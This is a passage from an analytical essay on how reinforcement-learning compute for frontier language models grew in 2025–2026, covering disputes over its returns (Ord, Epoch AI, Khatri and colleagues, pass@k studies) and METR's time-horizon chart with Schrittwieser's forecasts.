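| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 142,000 GPU-hours, $284,000 (disclosed); 0.3–1 × 10²³ operations (inferred) | 5% of chip time (from disclosed figures); 1–3% of operations (inferred) |
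| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 GPU-hours (disclosed) | Under 1% (inferred) |
| o3 (April 2025) | Ten times o1 (disclosed, but not labelled as RL) | Perhaps 10% (inferred) |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 2 × 10²⁶ operations (inferred) | About 100% (disclosed in a chart) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Ten times o3 (inferred) | Under 100% (inferred) |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | 20 times Composer 1 (disclosed) | Over 100%, all post-training (disclosed) |
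| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | – | Up to 570%, with further pretraining (from disclosed share) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (October 2026) | $2.6 million (disclosed) | – |

A growth curve drawn through this table would be misleading, because the models come from companies that use very different amounts of compute. RL compute rises at least 2,000-fold in the six months from R1 to Grok 4, but mostly because xAI uses compute far more freely than DeepSeek. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which came 15 months after Grok 4, used about a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated RL budget. The only disclosed ratios within a single company are OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3, xAI's increase of more than tenfold for Grok 4, and Cursor's twentyfold increase for Composer 1.5. All three are evidence that RL compute grew very fast over a short period, from a low starting point.

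The boundary of RL is also becoming less clear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialist models with GRPO, then combines them through on-policy distillation instead of a final round of RL. The combined model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would give each token. It still generates large amounts of text, as in RL, but it learns from a signal on every token. Whether the distillation counts as RL compute is largely a matter of definition.

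### Why the first increases were cheap

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until reasoning models arrived, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. At that ratio, even a huge increase in RL hardly shows in the total. With pretraining set at 1, the sums are:

| RL | Total training compute | RL's share | Growth in total from the row above |
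|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 5.5× |

If RL makes up a share *s* of training compute, multiplying RL compute by *m* multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)s. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raises the total by 9% when *s* is 1%, but raises it nearly tenfold when *s* is close to 100%.

Epoch AI put the cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, at roughly $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. If all the post-training money went to RL, the first tenfold increase in RL spending would add $18 million, the second $180 million and the third $1.8 billion. A company might approve the first increase without much discussion, but the third would be a major investment even for OpenAI.

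RL offered gains comparable to those from more pretraining, for much less compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in the GPT series, would have occupied around half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its customers and run experiments.

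Ord estimates that by November 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled. But the charts he relies on start from early points in o1's training, and o1's training alone accounts for a thousandfold increase. His estimates imply a hundredfold increase from the finished o1 to GPT-5. His main point holds for either figure, because another increase of the same size would now multiply total training compute by almost as much.

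Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the combined budget. Shifting compute from pretraining could at most double RL compute, because RL would already take half of the budget. At the pace from o1 to o3, tenfold every four months, RL compute would go from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. If the combined budget then grew 4× a year and the split stayed the same, the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

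Reusing a base model saves pretraining compute but not RL compute. SemiAnalysis identifies GPT-4o as the base of o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so OpenAI could reuse the same pretraining for several models. Each tenfold increase in RL still required ten times as many operations for RL.

### Epoch AI's forecast, a year later

In its 2025 study *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing at its early pace. Growth in RL compute would then fall to about 4× a year, and progress might slow too. Epoch AI also warned that developers could run out of suitable problems, or find that experiments cost far more than the final runs.

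The first part came true earlier than expected at xAI, with Grok 4. Cursor's models are a poor test because they passed only the pretraining compute of their own base models, not that of the industry's largest runs. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to, but not yet at, parity between reinforcement-learning and pretraining compute. None of the three had published the figures needed to check this.

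The forecast of slower growth afterwards is hard to check because Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, so growth at the frontier can't yet be measured from a later run. Among cheaper models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL cost about nine times as much as R1's 21 months earlier, or 3.5× growth a year. That is close to Epoch AI's 4×, but with two models from two companies, the match may be a coincidence. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training Cursor's next model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, but that total also has to cover pretraining.

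Capability growth has not slowed so far. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen at a constant rate since September 2024. Developers have also found more problems to train on than the study suggested they might. xAI expanded its set of problems with checkable solutions from mathematics and code to many other fields, and DeepSeek now generates new ones automatically.

Epoch AI's warning about experiments looks well founded. Epoch AI has since found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes trial runs, some of which test RL methods and problems. Published figures for a finished model usually leave these runs out. DeepSeek's figure of 142,000 GPU-hours, for example, excludes the experiments the company first ran on a smaller model. A company's total RL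 compute could therefore keep growing quickly even in a year when the RL stage of its released models barely grows.

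## 2025–2026: What more reinforcement learning buys

Developers could multiply RL compute quickly after 2024 because they had started with so little. In November 2025, Ord argued that they were getting little improvement for the compute they added. By his reading of OpenAI's charts, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised a mathematics score about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Much of the debate since then has been about how much one can conclude from those few charts.

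### Reading the slopes

Two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement plot the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Each has a logarithmic horizontal axis that spans a factor of about 100.

Over that range, the score rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL. At that rate, gaining 60 points from RL takes 60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, which makes it four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times. OpenAI's later chart of o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. That is 15.5 points per increase, which would put the figure at about 7,400,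 so 10,000 is a fair round number for this benchmark.

Ord's general rule is that multiplying RL compute by some factor helps as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. Ten times as much RL compute should help about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens. The rule held from o1 to o3. Ord says GPT-5 fits too, but he inferred its RL compute from the number of tokens it saved, so GPT-5 isn't independent evidence for the rule.

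His evidence on inference is broader. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on another version of AIME also rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, and several families of OpenAI models followed roughly the same slope on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. For RL, he has training curves from one company on one kind of test. He reasons that other companies can't have been scaling RL much better, because their models were about as good as OpenAI's. That is plausible, but their models also differed in pretraining, data and total compute.

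Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the RL data were too limited for strong conclusions, and that better algorithms could change the slope. Khatri and colleagues found in one comparison that the best RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, although the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. Since o3, developers have put much of their effort into RL for new kinds of task, which a chart of mathematics scores would not show.

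### The price of a GPT-sized step

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining compute by about 100. Ord estimates how much RL would give a similar boost. He draws on Jones's work on Hex and a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson to equate 100 times as much training with about 1,000 times as much inference. By his square-root rule, matching that increase in inference takes 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much RL.

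Ord calculates that if that increase applied to the whole of Grok 4's training, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five new data centres the size of the existing one. Training the model would use five years of the world's electricity production.

The figure of a million is fragile, because a modest error in either exchange rate changes the exponent. In Hex, Jones found that a tenfold increase in training matched a 15-fold increase in search, so a hundredfold increase in training matched a 225-fold increase in search, rather than 1,000-fold. If better methods have doubled the slope of RL since o3, a tenfold increase in RL now matches a tenfold increase in inference.

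| Inference worth 100× as much pretraining | RL needed at the o1 slope | RL needed at twice that slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× (Ord's figure) | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |
| 225× (Hex) | 51,000× | 225× |

Even the lowest of these is more than the 100-fold increase that pretraining would need, so Ord's ranking of the two still holds. But they range from an increase that developers could manage within several years to one that is physically unachievable.

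Ord concluded that another 10 or 100 times as much RL might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that cheap RL scaling would then be over. The second conclusion follows from the budget alone, since RL was close to taking half of it. The slope determines only how much each further, expensive increase is worth.

### Better training or longer reasoning?

Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

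As evidence, Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6 (a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which he assumes was its base. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and got nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis. Sonnet 3.6 was only slightly below each line. Ord credits RL with that small vertical gap, which is the improvement at the same length, and inference compute with the rest of the gain.

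| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, Sonnet 3.7's longest answers were about 30 times as long as Sonnet 3.6's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who collected the data, had credited RL with about half of the gain. They measured RL's effect by switching off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning mode. But even with reasoning off, the model wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6, so their figure for RL includes some of the benefit of longer answers.

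Ord's split attributes gains to inference compute alone when they also needed RL. Sonnet 3.6 could not have matched Sonnet 3.7 just by writing 30 times as much, and Ord himself says that RL made the longer reasoning possible. The table is a good guide to what the gains cost to use, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have happened without RL.

The same problem limits his exchange rate. Suppose one model levels off at 40% on a test however long it reasons, and a version with more RL levels off at 70%. Extra inference can replace the extra RL up to 40%, but no amount will get the first model to 60%. Epoch AI argues that newer models complete many long software tasks that older ones could not have completed with any amount of inference compute.

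Epoch AI agrees with Ord that such tasks take long outputs and are expensive at first. It doubts that they stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. If costs fall 5 to 10 times a year, a thirtyfold increase is offset in one and a half to two years.

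Some of the saving comes from training models on good outputs. In distillation, a developer has a strong model reason at length, then trains a smaller model to imitate its best solutions. AlphaGo Zero did something similar when its network learned from the results of its searches. Distillation uses inference compute once to produce a lasting improvement, which weakens Ord's distinction between giving a model more time and making it more intelligent.

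Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in costs may be overstated. Being able to reproduce last year's abilities cheaply also doesn't make it cheap to reach a new level for the first time, and Ord's argument is strongest on this point.

### Information per operation

Ord suspects that RL scales badly because its learning signal is much sparser than pretraining's. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives his estimate of how much information each token provides in pretraining. A language model chooses from up to about 100,000 tokens, so seeing the correct next one provides at most about 16 bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows which tokens are common, and it is about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

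In RL, a model receives at most one bit of information per attempt. Reasoning models of o1's generation probably wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If a long software task takes a million tokens, the difference is about 3 million times.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord's essay lists several reasons not to rely on them too heavily. Developers can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

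For its curve to have such a shallow slope, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on. A fixed disadvantage would not flatten the curve. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis and keep its slope.

Answers that get longer during training could have that effect. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If the compute per step grows at the same rate, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of a fixed length. This closely matches the slope that Ord measured, but OpenAI hasn't published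 the answer lengths needed to check the explanation. Developers could also avoid some of the extra compute by limiting how fast answers grow.

Ord's broader hypothesis is that RL's gains are narrow because it provides little information. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, while RL mostly improves what developers choose to train. Cheng and colleagues, the Berkeley team that had compared S-curves with log-linear ones, provide some support. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but not all its other abilities. The models were fairly small and trained for only 200 steps, so the result may not hold for a frontier model trained on many kinds of task at once.

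### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the training method changes the curve, which OpenAI's charts can't show. They mostly trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted the S-curve introduced earlier to each run, R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B), where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the halfway point and B sets the steepness.

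For their longest run, they estimated a ceiling of 0.645 and a steepness of 1.70. If the model had started at 25% (a figure chosen here only for illustration), its score at ten times C_mid would be

0.25 + 0.395 / (1 + 0.1^1.70) = 0.25 + 0.395 / 1.02 ≈ 0.637

| RL compute | Share of the total gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 2% | 25.8% |
| C_mid | 50% | 44.8% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 63.7% |
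| 100 × C_mid | Nearly 100% | 64.5% |

Increasing compute tenfold to reach C_mid adds 19 points, and the next tenfold increase adds another 19, but the one after that adds less than 1. Beyond that point, only a higher ceiling would help much.

Several changes raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision lifted it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the chips that wrote the answers and the chips that learned from them had been getting slightly different probabilities. A better loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also helped. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

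Other choices mostly affected speed. In one set-up, some chips keep generating answers while others update the model, which reduces idle time. This set-up reached about the same ceiling as the older method with less compute. Different ways of scaling the advantages, the numbers that determine which answers the algorithm reinforces, made little difference to speed or the ceiling.

A change that raises the performance ceiling in one recipe may not do so in another. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even the precision fix mattered little for the small model once the other choices were in place, although it still helped the larger one.

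### How far the curve predicts

To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and continued training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. For the larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

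A power law, the curve usually used for pretraining, wrongly predicted from the same early data that the small model would eventually solve everything, but its performance was levelling off near 65%.

These predictions are good, but they extend each run by a factor of only two or three and concern problems from the same collection as the training data. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on other subjects, their forecasts for mathematics held up well and those for coding and planning were less reliable. A developer can use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run, but it is much weaker evidence about what 100 times as much compute would do.

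Ord's straight line could easily be the middle of an S-curve, as Ord presumes. An S-curve that runs from 0% to 100% and passes through the 26% and 88% points on OpenAI's chart, which are four tenfold steps apart, has a steepness of B ≈ 0.33.

| Increase in RL compute | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 26% | 26% |
| 10× | 41.5% | 43% |
| 100× | 57% | 62% |
| 1,000× | 72.5% | 77% |
| 10,000× | 88% | 88% |
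| 100,000× | 103.5% | 94% |

Within the range of the chart, the straight line and the S-curve never differ by more than 5 points, which is hard to detect from a few noisy measurements. At the next step, the straight line passes 100%, while the S-curve rises only 6 points because few unsolved problems remain on the test. This small gain would not mean that RL had stopped improving the model.

OpenAI's curve is also much less steep than the one Khatri and colleagues measured, which made nearly all of its gain over two tenfold increases in compute. One possible reason is that OpenAI changed its problems, its methods or the length of its answers, raising the performance ceiling before the old one limited its gains. In that case, the curve reflects gains from research as well as compute, and Ord's slope would apply only to developers who kept improving their methods at a similar pace.

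### Dividing the budget

The return also depends on how a developer spends the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure a budget by the total number of attempts a model makes:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each step, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of steps. With 32 problems per step, a total of about a million attempts is enough for 4,000 steps with 8 attempts at each problem, or 500 steps with 64.

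In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three small models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On easier problems it levelled off at 512, and trying 2,048 did not help. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it levelled off at 256, and going higher led to overfitting, where a model does better on its training problems but not on new ones. More RL compute therefore helps more when a developer also adds problems and changes how attempts are divided among them than when it only trains for longer with its old settings.

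Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models at different stages of pretraining and reports that those with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more text also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If this also holds for frontier models, a slope measured on o1 would understate the gains from RL for a model with better pretraining.

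RL on its own can also scale predictably. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents from scratch to play the survival game Craftax and found that the best network size followed a power law in compute. But the largest run used only 10¹⁹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for R1's RL.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even a steep RL curve doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve problems that were beyond it or has only become more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem.

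Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable, while a high pass@k for large k means that it can solve many of the problems given enough attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. A base model that solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, but in 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve all of them. If RL raises its success rate to 70% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 42% while its pass@256 falls to 60%.

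Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. They compared models before and after RL, using Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

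A model can reach a correct answer by luck, so the team checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In five of six clear cases from AIME, the base model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution. For two other AIME problems, the base model would have been quite likely to write the same solutions as the RL model. The team concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not taught them new ways of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved the results however many attempts the models were given.

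Something similar happened with AlphaGo's policy network, which RL made a stronger player but a worse guide for the search. A language model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem is also searching, and its attempts also need to vary.

Liu, Diao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged RL expands the boundaries of what models can reason about. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. The team took several measures to keep the model's answers varied and its training stable, and reported that it found solution strategies the base model lacked.

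The two results are less contradictory than their titles suggest. Most of the models Yue and colleagues tested had trained on a narrow range of problems, and the coding model had trained for only 832 steps. In their own experiments, they used 8 attempts per problem, and increasing this to 32 slightly improved pass@k. The *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments suggest that large compute budgets call for many more attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL could eventually take a model past its base model.

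Later experiments found both patterns. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley mostly found that RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code. Large gains tended to appear where the base model had solved few problems.

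The *IsoCompute Playbook* supports the same conclusion. More attempts per problem in training mainly made a model more consistent on easy problems, while on hard ones they helped it find rare solutions. They did so even on problems that the base model had failed 128 times in a row, although the average score fell as coverage grew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue and colleagues, that RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if developers control the order of the training problems.

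None of this proves that RL creates new strategies. Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen approached 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each. After RL, it used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach that was missing from the base model's 16. Such a small sample could easily have missed approaches the base model already had, since one it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that changing how often a system uses its existing strategies is enough to make pass@k rise or fall.

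More attempts can't fully settle whether a solution was already within the base model, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of a hard theorem. If a solution would turn up only once in a trillion attempts, saying that the base model contains it has no practical use. A more useful test is whether anyone could feasibly find the solution without RL and recognise it among the failures. A good set of tests makes it easy to pick out one working program from 1,000 attempts, but picking out a good business plan may be harder than writing one.

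On long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every step has to go right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about twice in every 10 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 37% of the time. The task has gone from practically impossible to feasible, even though RL might not have taught the model any step it couldn't already do.

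## 2025–2026: The time-horizon chart and its shape

The best-known chart of AI progress ranks models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, published it in March 2025. The chart showed that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Schrittwieser used it that September to argue that most people were misreading AI progress, and the dates for two of his three forecasts have now passed. METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models well, so the newest part of the curve is the least certain.

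### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person needs only seconds to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, about an hour to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A program scores every attempt.

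METR measured the length of most tasks by timing skilled professionals as they did them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the professionals.

For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

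p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the S-curve for RL runs, but it slopes downwards and uses task length instead of compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizons in the paper, 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that β is close to 1, which simplifies the formula to h / (h + t).

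| Length of task | Chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

On the same curve, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds.

The time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

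The fitted curve can also miss the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved around 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. Its horizon came out at 59 minutes because a smooth curve could not fit both results closely. The post warns against drawing large conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 samples.

### A shorter doubling time

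Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons against release dates and found that they doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. They trusted this slope more than any single point on the chart. If METR had chosen tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would be about the same. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would delay the date at which the trend reaches any given length by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

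A faster pace was already visible in 2025. The models from 2024 alone gave a doubling every 104 days, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. METR had added tasks lasting a few seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the trend further back. The seven-month figure is an average over that longer period.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It had added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 of the others.

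| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The first row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the other two rows, part of the acceleration comes from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but considers the new set better overall.

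But METR's choices explain only part of the faster trend. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, including the ECI, and reasoning models seem to have driven it.

### The longest tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. As models began to solve even these tasks, the upper limits of the time-horizon estimates became very loose.

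| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

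The last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the rest come from METR's January release. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was.

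Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are thin. Correcting it shortened the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a time horizon of around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By August, it had not published horizons for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

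Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

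### Schrittwieser's essay

Schrittwieser, then at Anthropic, published "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" in September 2025. He compared talk of an AI bubble to the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility although anyone who extended the curve of cases could see it coming. He thought people were making the same mistake with AI when they saw a model get something wrong and concluded that AI would never do the job, or noticed little difference between two releases and concluded that progress had stopped.

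The comparison shows why current performance is a poor guide to an exponential process. An outbreak of 1,000 cases that doubles every three days reaches a million in a month. At the same rate it would reach everyone on Earth in ten weeks, but real epidemics slow well before then because they run out of people to infect. Extending the Covid-19 curve worked for the early weeks of the pandemic but would have been badly wrong over the year. The size of the population put a known limit on Covid-19 infections, but nobody knows where the limit for AI is, or whether it is close enough to matter.

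Schrittwieser's evidence was METR's chart, on which the latest models had passed two hours, and GDPval, a new test from OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations in nine industries. A model produces a piece of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan, and other professionals compare it with an expert's version without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

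METR's tasks are nearly all about software, and GDPval added evidence about other kinds of work. It was weaker evidence of an exponential because its scores are percentages, which have to level off even if the models keep improving.

Schrittwieser made three forecasts:

- Models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.
- At least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026.
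- Models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

He called this a relatively conservative extrapolation, and the arithmetic supports that description for the first forecast. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. The time horizon would have reached eight hours by late August 2026 on the seven-month trend, and by the beginning of April if it doubled every 131 days.

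### How the forecasts turned out

By METR's central estimates, the first forecast came true early. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February, although the lower end of its confidence interval was 5 hours, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May.

The forecast probably failed at a higher standard of reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to five times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still held in mid-2026, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of only three to four hours with 80% success. Evidence from ordinary work is also less favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 35% success rate in October on research tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate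 what AI can do inside companies.

The forecast is therefore right if "work for a full day" means having an even chance of finishing a well-defined software task that takes a person eight hours, but wrong if it means that someone can give a model a day's work and expect the model to finish it.

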